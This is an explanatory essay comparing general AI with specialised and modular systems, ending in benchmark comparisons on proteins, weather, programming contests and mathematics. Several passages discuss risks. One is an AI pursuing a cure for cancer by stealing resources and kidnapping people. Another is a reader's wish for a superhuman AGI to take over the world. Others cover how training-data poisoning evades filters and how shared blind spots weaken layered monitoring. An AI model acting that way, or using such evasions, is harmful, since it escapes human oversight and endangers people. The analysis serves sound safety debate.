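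Goldfeder and colleagues recommend self-supervised learning and world models, although their definition doesn't depend on either. Self-supervised learning means learning from data that nobody has labelled, for example by predicting hidden parts of a video from the rest. Language models already learn from text this way. A world model is a system's internal simulation of how things behave, which it can use to try out actions before taking them. Goldfeder and colleagues want world models to predict the important features of a situation rather than every pixel. LeCun hopes to build such models from video at his new company, according to Fortune (2026), and he doesn't believe that training on text alone can ever produce human-level intelligence.

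One argument against ordinary language models is that their errors build up. If a model has probability e of making a fatal mistake at each step, the chance that n steps are all correct is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1%, that chance is 37% for a hundred steps and only 0.004% for a thousand. But the formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. Models that check and revise their work can recover from mistakes, and GPT-5.6 Sol could hardly have solved the cycle double cover conjecture without doing so.

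SAI is less different from AGI than it sounds, because a system that can learn to beat people at any human task is general in the learning sense. In some ways it is more general than AGI as most people define it, since it must also cover physical work and useful tasks beyond human ability. Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is closest to François Chollet's, which is about efficiency in learning, and that they object to calling such an ability general. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to use the word "general".

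In practice, though, a system with SAI doesn't need to have all its skills at the same time. A hospital could have one copy learn to read scans, and a shipping company could have another learn to plan routes, without either copy being able to do the other's job. This fits the evidence about sharing and negative transfer quite well, since the copies can share their early training and then specialise separately. The finished systems would be specialised, but whatever learned the tasks would be general, so SAI is not an example of how to do without generality altogether.

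Speed of learning is harder to measure than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. One system might master a task in an hour after seeing a thousand examples, while another takes ten hours but needs only five examples. Which is faster depends on whether time or data is scarce. A system trained on a very similar task will also seem to learn quickly. Chollet's definition is meant to correct for this by accounting for what the system knew beforehand and how much experience it had.

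A ranking by learning speed can also depend entirely on which tasks count. For example, system A might learn nine kinds of office work in one hour each but need 100 hours to learn a laboratory technique, while system B needs five hours for each of the ten tasks. A averages 10.9 hours and B averages 5, so B looks more adaptable. Without the laboratory technique, A is five times as fast. Goldfeder and colleagues limit SAI to tasks that have "utility" outside the human range, but they don't define the word, and they consider the choice of definition largely separate from their argument. That choice affects the ranking, however, because it determines which tasks count. A fair test would have to cover a wide variety of tasks, so breadth would again be part of the measure.

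Other researchers are also interested in adaptability, and people who disagree about the word "general" can agree that current models lack it. In a September 2026 episode of Shwartz-Ziv and Roush's *The Information Bottleneck*, Sara Hooker, who runs the company Adaptation Lab, argued that models should continuously adapt to new tasks, users and environments instead of staying fixed after training. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, thinks he would have called the models of 2026 AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. But he considered them unable to learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*.

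### The subtraction test

A thought experiment called the subtraction test is a more direct way to ask whether generality is required. If a separate narrow system did each of the things that AI companies hope AGI will do, such as mathematical reasoning, long projects, automated research and ordinary paid work, would anything be lost?

If nothing would be lost, "general intelligence" was only a short name for the list of particular abilities. This challenge is useful because supporters of AGI must then say what they want beyond those abilities. Hardly anyone values generality for its own sake, as people value happiness or justice. People want it because they expect general systems to cost less, find connections between fields or cope with surprises.

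Nobody can complete the list, because people cannot foresee every problem. The imagined collection of narrow systems may therefore be no help when an unforeseen problem comes up. A defender of the test can reply that adaptability is just another specific ability and add it to the list. But a system that can learn whatever the list has left out is general, so the collection would no longer consist only of narrow systems.

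The test works much better for benefits that people can specify in advance. Someone who wants fewer spelling mistakes, better weather forecasts and faster reading of X-rays loses little by getting them from three separate systems. The test works less well for a research assistant wanted for the next thirty years, because people can't say today what it will have to do.

Another comparison separates the number of skills from the ability to build on them. One system has 1,000 skills but can't use any of them to learn something new. Another has only 100 skills, but they carry over to domains slightly different from the ones it knows. Which system is better depends on how far the second can get by using each new skill to learn the next.

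Suppose each skill lets the second system learn one more, so its total doubles at each step. After four steps it has 1,600 skills, more than the first system. But if the skills learned at each step are a fifth worse than the previous step's, those from the fourth step are about 41% as good as the ones it started with. The first system's 1,000 dependable skills would probably be the better choice for brain surgery, if they include it. Even rough skills may be worth having for exploring an unfamiliar field.

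A wide range of abilities is weak evidence of adaptability. A developer could produce such a system by training it separately on a thousand tasks, and its users might not notice that it adapts poorly until they asked for something new. Adaptability doesn't require a wide range of abilities at the start either. Bacteria are extremely adaptable over many generations, although a single bacterium can do very little.

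### A good future without AGI

In his essay *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* (2023), Karl von Wendt rejects the common belief that we must choose between a wonderful but dangerous future with AGI and a poor one without it. He points out that almost all past technology was specialised. Cars can't fly, and aeroplanes are no use for getting to the supermarket. Electricity has countless uses, but generating, distributing and using it takes many different machines. Yet someone from the seventeenth century would think the world built with these specialised technologies was magical.

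Von Wendt expects the same of specialised AI. He mentions self-driving cars, automated production and cures for most diseases. He believes that narrow systems working with each other and with people could achieve almost anything, including new inventions. He thought AlphaFold was more valuable to humanity than the language models of the time.

He concedes that a superintelligent AGI could very likely do many things that no network of narrow systems could do, and that building all the narrow systems might be harder and more expensive. But he claims that people can get enough of AGI's benefits without building it, and that the rest are not worth the risk of creating a system that nobody can control.

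Whether the additional benefits of AGI are worth the risk depends on how likely it is to have the right goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AGI with the right goals would be worth 100, an AGI with the wrong goals −1,000, and a future with only specialised systems 60. If p is the probability that the goals are right, AGI has the higher expected value only if 100p − 1,000(1 − p) is more than 60, which requires p to be above 96%. If specialised systems were worth only 10, p would still have to be above about 92%. Someone who accepts von Wendt's view of the dangers can therefore prefer specialised systems even while being quite pessimistic about their usefulness. Their usefulness matters much more to someone who thinks the danger is small.

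Most of the objections from readers were about whether anyone could prevent AGI. One reader asked how governments could stop every person and every country from building it for the next two hundred years. Another thought a permanent ban would mean taking computers back to the 1970s. Von Wendt replied that he had not claimed prevention would be easy, only that a great future doesn't need AGI. Other readers cited the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons as evidence that countries can restrain themselves even when each has a reason to cheat. Even if AGI is inevitable, von Wendt could still be right that people don't need it.

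Some objections do affect von Wendt's main claim. One reader observed that general systems have repeatedly beaten narrow ones as problems became more complex and computers more powerful. If that continues, specialised systems may fall short on the problems people most want help with. Another warned that narrow systems could become parts or tools of a general agent, and that building either kind takes much the same expertise. Von Wendt himself says that interacting narrow systems might together form something like an AGI. Letting them work together more freely can provide more of AGI's benefits, but it also makes it harder to say that nobody has built one.

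The same reader named a benefit that would require a general system, which was to have a superhuman AGI take over the world and keep people from ruining it. Few people would hope for this, but specialised tools could not substitute for AGI for those who do.

A sympathetic reader compared AGI to stem cells, which can turn into many other kinds of cell but are especially likely to become cancerous. By this reader's count, an adult body has more than 30 trillion cells and only about 200,000 stem cells, or one for every 150 million specialised cells. The reader suggested keeping the number of AGIs closer to zero until people know better what they are doing. The comparison supports specialisation for most work, but it is also awkward for von Wendt, because specialised cells come from stem cells, and a body without any could not go on replacing its blood. Building specialised AI systems also takes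 general intelligence, though so far human engineers have been able to supply it.

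## Proposals to get the benefits without a single general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed dividing work, including the work of AI engineers, among limited AI systems that could together keep adding new abilities. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants to stop any one system from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. El-Mhamdi and colleagues (2025) want developers to build complex software from small parts, each with a precisely stated job and few permissions.

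### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler observes that people value AI for what it does, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. He calls each of these functions a service. A typical service receives a request, uses a limited amount of time and computing power, and returns a result. He uses the term comprehensive AI services (CAIS) for a collection of services that covers practically every task, including developing new services.

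An AI service can have broad knowledge and still do only one narrow task. A translation system benefits from knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it only turns one text into another. Drexler expects that if developers train it for efficiency as well as quality, it will use its knowledge only for translation, because the training would penalize any other computation.

In CAIS, the development services provide the adaptability, so the products can remain specialised. Suppose a hospital wants software that recognises a rare lung disease on scans, and no existing service can do this. One AI system interprets the request and asks the hospital to clarify it. Others propose designs, train several candidates and test them. Once the hospital is using the best one, further systems monitor its mistakes, collect feedback and prepare an improved version. The scan reader stays the same between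 upgrades and cannot build other software.

Drexler argues that AI research could speed itself up without a goal-driven agent, because it consists of tasks that people do. If AI can gradually speed up every human task, it can speed up every part of AI research. The argument is valid, but it assumes a great deal, because those tasks include choosing research questions and inventing new methods, for which a general system seems hardest to replace.

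Drexler wants to keep generality. He writes that the "C" in CAIS, which stands for "comprehensive", is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, and he includes a service that coordinates all the others behind a single interface. The collection can contain agents, as long as they have limited jobs. He wants to avoid an opaque agent that rewrites itself and pursues broad goals in the world. If the abilities are in separate services, engineers can test each service by itself, let several compete, and use some to look for faults in others.

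In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler proposes that people choose among competing plans that some AI systems draw up and others criticise. Specialised systems then carry out parts of the chosen plan, each with its own budget and authority, while other systems check the results. He compares this to how large organisations sent spacecraft to the Moon, although nobody in them understood the whole project.

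The blog post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the 2019 report, objects that Drexler overlooked how developers would make the services. They now train one large general model and adapt it cheaply to many tasks. In the post's example, automating a task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation another $1 billion. One task costs the same either way, but a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion from scratch and only about $1.1 trillion with the general model.

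If costs are anything like this, automation will arrive much more suddenly than in Drexler's picture, and only a few companies will be able to afford the general model. A flaw in that model could also appear in services throughout the economy. The post still predicts that many finished services will be specialised, because smaller models are cheaper to run. So CAIS may describe the products well even if the cheapest way to make them is to start with a general system.

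### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for closing the "gates" to AGI and building powerful tools instead. The executive summary defines full AGI by three properties: autonomy, generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre thinks the danger lies in combining all three at or above the level of the best human experts. People are effective because they combine these properties, and a machine that did the same could replace people entirely.

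If each property is either high or low, there are eight combinations, and Aguirre rules out only one of them. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* gives examples of systems with just one of the properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but not autonomous or very capable, and AlphaGo is extremely capable but plays only Go. Aguirre considers such systems the least problematic. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but also riskier. In practice, all three properties come in degrees, so someone has to decide how much of each is too much.

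Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI", but he doesn't claim that they are safe. A chainsaw can kill someone, but it is dangerous in a different way from a pet tiger. He also wants people to make the important decisions, with guarantees for whatever a system does by itself. A guarantee is a number, such as the probability of a certain failure, and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures.

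Some properties could be proved mathematically. Programmers can already prove simple facts about short programs, and Aguirre hopes that AI will help them prove facts about much larger systems, such as that a person can always shut them down. Such a proof would be valuable, but people would still need to notice when a system should be shut down.

Tool AI can be quite broad. Aguirre suggests that a developer with a fixed amount of computing power might use half for general training and half for training on a narrow range of tasks. The result would be superhuman in that range and near human level elsewhere. He also wants developers to combine AI models with ordinary software in ways that people can follow. No part would be close to AGI, although the whole could be highly general and highly capable. He relies on control over the whole to keep such a system from passing the gate.

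### Small parts with few permissions

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that general models are harder to defend against attackers. To make a model general, developers train it on extremely varied data, usually from huge collections of web pages that include dubious sources. A fake or private item is fairly easy to spot among a million chest scans, but much harder to spot among recipes, jokes, medical advice and computer code, where hardly anything looks out of place.

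General models also tend to have more parameters, which makes it easier for an attacker to "poison" the training by planting harmful examples. Each training example produces a change to every parameter. Suppose the changes from clean examples vary randomly around the correct change, with a standard deviation of 1 for each of d parameters. The change from a typical clean example is then about √d away from the correct one. A filter that removes only unusually distant examples will therefore miss planted examples whose changes are also √d away, even if those changes are all in the same direction.

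If 1% of the examples are fake, they shift the average by about 0.01 × √d, where d is the number of parameters. The shift is 0.01 with one parameter, which hardly matters, but 10 with a million parameters, which is ten times the normal variation in any one parameter. Defence is harder in large models but may still be possible, because a better filter might detect that so many examples point the same way.

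Protecting privacy also gets harder as models grow. The leading method, differential privacy, adds random noise to every parameter during training to obscure the influence of any one person's data, so the total noise grows with the number of parameters. Models that accept longer inputs also give attackers more room to write a "jailbreak", a text that gets the model to ignore its rules.

Only the argument about varied data is directly about breadth, while the others are about size. A specialised video recommender with trillions of parameters would be just as exposed to poisoning as a general model of the same size. Specialisation improves security here only if it lets developers use smaller models, shorter inputs or cleaner data.

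El-Mhamdi and colleagues' argument from software engineering applies more widely. Engineers divide a complex program into modules, each with a stated function, so that they can build and test each one separately. Their example is SHA-256, a function that computes a 256-bit number, or fingerprint, from a file of almost any length. Changing a single letter produces a completely different fingerprint, so people can use fingerprints to check whether anyone has altered a download.

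SHA-256 only computes a hash of a file, and a published rule determines the correct hash for every file. Researchers have therefore been able to study the same function for decades, and programmers use it in virtually all complex software. A general model would be hard to study as thoroughly, because nobody can list everything it should do and its developers may replace it before the study is finished.

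Stating a module's function also shows which permissions it needs. Software that reads scans needs the scans and a processor, but no access to the internet, the webcam or other files. Under the principle of least privilege, engineers give it only the permissions it needs, so an attacker who takes it over can do only the damage those permissions allow. Engineers can also keep several independently written versions of an important module, so that if one fails, another can replace it.

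Even a module with few permissions can do harm if other parts of the system act on its output without checking it. For example, if an email program automatically sends whatever a language model writes, an attacker can use the model to spread a spam worm. Dividing a system into modules therefore means someone has to check what passes between them.

Many useful tasks are also much harder to specify than SHA-256. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that nobody can fully define a correct translation or a good recommendation, so for such systems they want clearly specified governance instead. They also warn against specialising too far, since a tool that fits one setting perfectly may be useless in any other. If software divides up the work automatically, someone still has to decide who or what defines each part's speciality.

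### Two ways to find a drug

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs and often kills. A general agent and a chain of specialised systems would look for a drug to treat it in quite different ways.

The general agent is still hypothetical. In a footnote to Keep The Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Aguirre imagines an AGI running a research hospital, where it reads every new paper, analyses all the patients' data, designs treatments and manages clinical trials. If someone asked it for a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, it could choose a protein to target, design a molecule and order the laboratory tests. If it later had to interpret a side effect, it would still have its reasons for choosing that protein.

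Critics worry about giving an agent a goal as broad as curing cancer. Drexler quotes an often-discussed example in which an AI pursues this goal by stealing resources and kidnapping people to experiment on, because its instructions don't rule this out. He replies that medical research consists of many tasks, including human supervision. Laws and hospital rules require supervision for experiments on people, so software that avoided it would not be doing the job properly.

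Part of the specialised chain already exists. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine has used it to develop rentosertib, a drug that blocks a protein called TNIK. The company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes separate programs for choosing the protein, designing the molecule and predicting trial results.

To find the protein, researchers trained the first program, PandaOmics, on data from patients with lung fibrosis and on texts such as scientific reports. According to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, they then applied several filters to find targets that a small molecule could block and that were new enough to patent. They picked TNIK from the resulting short list. People chose the filters, and the patent filter served the company's commercial interests as well as those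 of patients.

The second program, Chemistry42, needed the shape of the part of TNIK that the drug would attach to, not just the protein's name. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that the program then generated molecules that would bond with that part and fill a deep pocket in the protein. Missing information of this kind is fairly easy to supply because a protein structure, unlike the reasons for choosing a target, has a standard format.

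The company then tested its candidate on animals and on 78 healthy volunteers. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from discovering the target to a candidate for further testing. The industry usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

The next trial randomly divided 71 patients among three doses and a placebo. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that after 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out after a deep breath had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fallen by 20.3 with the placebo. This is promising, but each group had only about 18 people. A trial with 320 patients is now testing the drug for 52 weeks. When the first patient received the drug in September, Insilico Medicine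 (2026) quoted the physician in charge, Zuojun Xu, as saying that under favourable conditions, approval would take three to four years from the start of this trial.

The table compares who would make the main decisions on each route.

| Decision | General agent | Specialised chain |
|---|---|---|
| Which protein to attack | The agent | Researchers, using a list from software |
| Which molecule to develop | The agent | The company, using designs from software |
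| How to run the trials | The agent, under legal supervision | Physicians |
| Whether to approve the drug | Regulators | Regulators |

If the general agent only found the same drug faster, patients would not get it much sooner. Even producing a candidate instantly would save only 18 months, and the last trial and approval alone take at least three years. Earlier targets for this disease have failed in patients, so the agent could help far more by choosing targets that are less likely to fail.

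People fill most of the gaps in Insilico's chain, but another AI system can fill some of them. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025) describes a supervisor that coordinates five agents that specialize in diseases, biological pathways, molecules, proteins and safety. In one case, a user asked it to find existing drugs that might help with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The disease agent identified the key genes, and the pathway agent worked out which biological mechanisms those genes affect.

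*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2025) went further by joining agents that search the literature to agents that analyse data. The system proposed a way to treat dry macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness, suggested experiments and used the results to form new hypotheses. It identified the drug ripasudil as a promising candidate. Systems like this make hand-offs between specialists much easier, but the coordinator needs to understand something of every specialist's work, and the more gaps it fills, the more it resembles the virtual biologist that the chain was supposed to replace.

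### Tools that become agents

Turning a tool into an agent takes very little extra software. A program can prompt a language model for the next step, carry it out, feed back the result and repeat. Users save work by letting this loop run longer without checking it. Bostrom and Gwern's prediction that people will keep handing over tasks therefore applies to systems that originally only answered questions.

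Aguirre concedes that strengthening one of his three properties tends to strengthen the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. He suggests training models with a limited ability to plan, or "oracles" that avoid answering questions about what to do. Both limits would make the tool less useful for long projects, so companies would have a reason to remove them.

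Drexler replies that competition makes it worthwhile to hand only some decisions to AI. Missile defence and high-speed trading are too fast for people, but a strategy takes time to carry out, so leaders can usually think before choosing one. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Drexler adds that in an emergency, a leader could scan those options and quickly choose one on instinct.

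However, choosing from a list can leave a person with little control. Suppose software narrows a million molecules to five, and a chemist picks one. The software has cut the options by a factor of 200,000 and the chemist by five. The chemist has more influence if she can reject all five or change the criteria, as Insilico's researchers could with their filters. Drexler's reply therefore depends on people having enough time and knowledge to question the options.

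Readers of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argued about whether AI was already moving away from services. One pointed out that the field had produced three big companies with three big models, when it could have produced a world of separate modules. The same reader argued that all the copies of a model had the same memories and much the same values, so they might act like one agent. The post's author replied that GPT-4, the model under discussion, was still a limited service and did not pursue long-term plans with its copies.

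Since then, leading models have become agents that can carry out long tasks, which supports the reader who expected services to move in that direction. But Drexler was right that much of AI would consist of interacting systems. In Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits him with foreseeing this before ChatGPT. Drexler now argues that most "agentic" software organises limited tasks and does not pursue goals of its own. An agent that fixes a bug and then stops fits his proposal, even if it works for hours without help.

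### When the parts add up to a general system

A group of AI systems may be general even if none of its members is. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think AGI may first appear as a network of agents with complementary skills.

They give the example of a financial report. One agent takes the assignment and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. A network that can do this for enough kinds of task is general in its range, and it is also adaptable if its agents can find or buy the skills they lack.

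Such a system could be hard to recognise. Developers can test a single model before they release it, but different companies may own the parts of a network, and it may have formed without anyone planning it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring whether groups of agents regularly solve problems that no member can solve, and whether they form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. Such a system could emerge gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for distributing the work.

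Adding people to a group of AI agents does not necessarily prevent patchwork AGI. Tomašev and colleagues would still use the term, in a weaker sense, if the AI agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs such as physical work. People's roles therefore matter as well as their number. In drug discovery, for example, a technician who carries out an experiment for a coordinating AI does not control the project, but a researcher who decides which diseases and risks matter has some control.

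Drexler already accepts this point, since he intends the whole collection to be general. Aguirre also accepts general composites if people control them strictly. The objection is harder for El-Mhamdi and colleagues to answer, because they define generality by what outside users can ask a system to do. If a company puts a thousand specialised modules behind one chat window, the product is general by their definition, although the modules may still be easier to test.

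Testing the modules is not enough either. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists several ways a group can fail even when each agent behaves well. Agents may understand a shared task differently, agree too early on a wrong answer, or pass on an error that others then build on. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between checking each agent and showing that the whole system is safe. For example, a molecule designer might correctly follow a wrong description of a protein, and a safety checker might correctly approve the resulting molecule for the wrong use.

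Tomašev and colleagues want to keep agents in controlled markets, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. People would check the agents' outputs before they affected the outside world. The plan has four layers of defence: the design of the market, the safety of individual agents, monitoring, and regulation. If each layer missed one dangerous event in ten and they failed independently, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. If every layer relied on the same underlying model, a single blind spot could let through almost one in ten. Drexler's idea of using AI systems to check each other has the same weakness, so the checkers should come from different developers or at least have different training.

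The possibility of patchwork AGI is therefore a good objection to the hope of getting all the benefits without generality, but a weaker one to doing without a single general agent. A composite system still lets people inspect a result, withhold a permission or replace a part, but only if its designers preserve these options as the system grows.

### Rivals who build the general agent anyway

One company or country may choose safer designs while a rival builds a general agent. Drexler thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless someone prevents it, because so many want to. He also admits that advanced AI services would make them easier to build. He suggests using the services first to prepare defences and work on controlling such agents. This could work if the defenders have good enough services and use them in time, but it gives no protection against a rival who builds such an agent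 first.

Drexler also argues that racing is less worthwhile than it seems. If AI makes the world's resources a thousand times larger, sharing in that growth at all matters more than getting a bigger share. He assumes that each doubling of someone's resources is worth the same to them. Suppose two rivals each have half of today's resources. If they share the growth equally, each gets about 10 doublings. If they race and the winner takes 90%, the winner gets about 10.8 doublings and the loser about 7.6.

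A race with even chances of winning is worth 9.2 doublings on average, which is less than sharing is worth, even if the race cannot end in disaster. Even a rival certain to win would do better by sharing if racing had more than about an 8% chance of leaving everyone with no growth. But the calculation leaves out what the winner might do to the loser. A government that expects its rival to use the extra resources for an attack may race even at very poor odds. Drexler recognises this problem and hopes that better verification and purely defensive weapons would reduce the fear.

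Aguirre instead wants governments to limit how much computing power developers can use to train and run AI. He would also make developers strictly liable for any harm caused by systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, while giving makers of more limited systems some legal protection. The computing limits should be easier to enforce because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. The limits could also leave many specialised systems unaffected. Aguirre estimates, for example, that AlphaFold used a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4.

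A limit on computation becomes less effective, however, as developers learn to build equally capable systems with less computation. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and get their rivals to do the same. Aguirre thinks countries have a selfish reason to agree, because an AGI would take power from whoever built it. That reason will persuade only governments that share his doubts about controlling AGI, because a government that expects to stay in control will see AGI as a decisive advantage.

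Aguirre favors waiting because people can still build AGI later if they learn how to do it safely, but they may not be able to undo a disaster. He believes almost everyone would still receive the benefits. Some people with pulmonary fibrosis would not live long enough to receive them. He acknowledges that slower medical progress is a real drawback, but he thinks new treatments would be of little use if AI led to a global conflict or the collapse of society.

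## Do general or specialised systems do better in practice?

Waiting to build AGI means giving up fewer benefits if specialised systems can do most of the same work in the meantime. Developers have tried both kinds of system on scientific prediction, programming contests and mathematics, but few of the comparisons isolate the effect of generality, because many of the specialised systems started out as general models and the systems compared rarely had equal computing power.

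### Proteins and weather

AlphaFold is the best-known success of a specialised system. In CASP14, a 2020 contest, research groups predicted protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's predictions of a protein's backbone were typically off by about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method was typically off by 2.8 ångströms.

Weather forecasting provides a similar example. In 2023, Google DeepMind tested GraphCast, which learns only from weather records, against the main forecasting system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

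These results show that a specialised system was enough for each task, but not that specialised systems beat general ones, because neither comparison included a general system. AlphaFold was compared with other programs for predicting protein structures, and the European system only forecasts weather.

Later models in both fields were broader. AlphaFold 3 (2024) also covers DNA, RNA and small molecules, and it beat several tools built for one kind of molecular interaction. Microsoft's Aurora (2025) learned from many kinds of atmospheric data before its developers adapted it to air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone tracks, and it beat existing forecasts of all three. This fits the argument for pooled learning, but each model learned only from data in its own field and can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter.

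### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, allows a more direct comparison. Contestants get six problems worth 100 points each, may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and earn partial credit for solving easier versions called subtasks.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company turned its general reasoning model o1 into a specialist called o1-ioi for the 2024 contest. Researchers trained the model further on difficult programming problems and wrote software to choose among its answers. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. The software ran them on test inputs, grouped programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups and submitted programs from the best ones.

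The researchers later gave the same problems to o3, OpenAI's next general model, without that software. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 that had taken it the most computation to write. They also compared the models on CodeForces, a website that rates competitive programmers much as chess federations rate players.

| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score out of 600 |
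|---|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 156 (random choice of submissions) |
| o1-ioi with selection software | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 (general) | 2724 | 395.64 |

Specialising o1 to produce o1-ioi raised its rating by 541 points, with most of the gain coming from the selection software rather than the extra training. The next general model, o3, then beat o1-ioi by 510 points. On this kind of scale, a 510-point lead means finishing ahead about 95% of the time. In the olympiad, o3 passed the gold medal threshold of about 360 points, while o1-ioi ranked in the middle of the field. During training, o3 also learned on its own to write a slow but simple program and use it to check a faster one.

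However, o3 was trained with much more computing power than o1, and the version that took the olympiad had more recent data. The researchers do not report how o3 would have done with extra training for the contest. The study is therefore good evidence that a new general model can outperform a specialised one from the year before, but it doesn't show that specialising the new model would have brought no benefit.

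A study from the chip company NVIDIA, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to answering that. It compared two models, Nano and Ultra, before and after contest training. Nano uses 3 billion parameters for each piece of text and Ultra uses 55 billion. The table gives average scores for single attempts on the 2025 IOI, the ICPC (a university contest) and LiveCodeBench Pro (a collection of contest problems).

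| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nano after contest training | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Ultra | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Ultra after contest training | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| GLM 5.2 (general) | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

Contest training helped both models on all three tests, but it helped the weak model far more than the strong one. GLM 5.2, a general model from China that did not have this training, still beat both specialists.

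A third version, which the researchers prepared specifically for the 2026 olympiad, scored 535.4 out of 600 in an unofficial run under contest conditions. The best human scored 498.27. This was the first time an AI system had outscored every human contestant on an IOI problem set.

Much of that strength probably came from search rather than specialised knowledge. On the 2025 problems, contest training raised Ultra's single-attempt score from about 273 points to 304, and a search procedure then raised the score to 502. In each round, the procedure generated up to 200 programs, submitted ten that differed from each other, and used their scores to guide the next round. General models can use such procedures too. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes one that generates many programs and chooses among them.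 With it, gpt-oss-120b, a general OpenAI model, achieved gold-medal performance on the 2025 problems.

### The price of a small specialist

Nano's results are the best evidence here that specialised systems can be cheaper. After contest training, it beat the original Ultra on the olympiad and came within three percentage points of it on the other two tests, while using about an eighteenth as many parameters for each piece of text. It should therefore be much cheaper to run, although the price also depends on how much text each model writes before answering.

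Training the specialist also costs money. Suppose, with invented prices, that the large general model costs $1 per problem, the small specialist costs 6 cents, and training the specialist costs $100,000. The specialist saves money overall only after about 106,000 problems. A company that checks code all day could reach that number quickly, but a laboratory with a few hundred hard problems never would.

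The small specialist also depended heavily on a general model. Nano was trained on 1.2 million worked solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it scored slightly higher than that model on LiveCodeBench Pro, 71.6% against 69.5%. Ultra did better than Nano on all three tests after training on less than half as many worked solutions. Ficek and colleagues conclude that when size and running costs matter little, lightly training a strong model can work better than extensively training a small one.

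### From olympiad provers to general language models

Mathematics changed in a similar way. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. AlphaGeometry solved only geometry problems, and AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them.

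A year later, a general OpenAI language model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 olympiad and earned 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. Like the human contestants, it had two sessions of four and a half hours, and it wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools or the internet. OpenAI credits general-purpose reinforcement learning rather than a "narrow, task-specific methodology", in an announcement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Jerry Tworek said that the company used the same reinforcement learning system for its entry in a programming contest and for an agent that operates a computer.

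The two olympiads had different problems, and OpenAI had an extra year in which AI was improving quickly, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from generality. But the results show that a system can be very good at mathematics without being built only for it. OpenAI's system also needed less time and less human help than its specialised predecessors.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. It was a language model trained for general reasoning, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

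The clearest evidence for general models came in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports results that an internal version of Astra produced in fields as different as sphere packing, group theory and quantum complexity. Generating the text for all ten solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000, or $200 per solution. GPT-6 Astra, the general product that OpenAI released the following month, scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics.

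OpenAI has disclosed less about the model behind its larger results. In September, the company proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal system. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" and ran about 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars.

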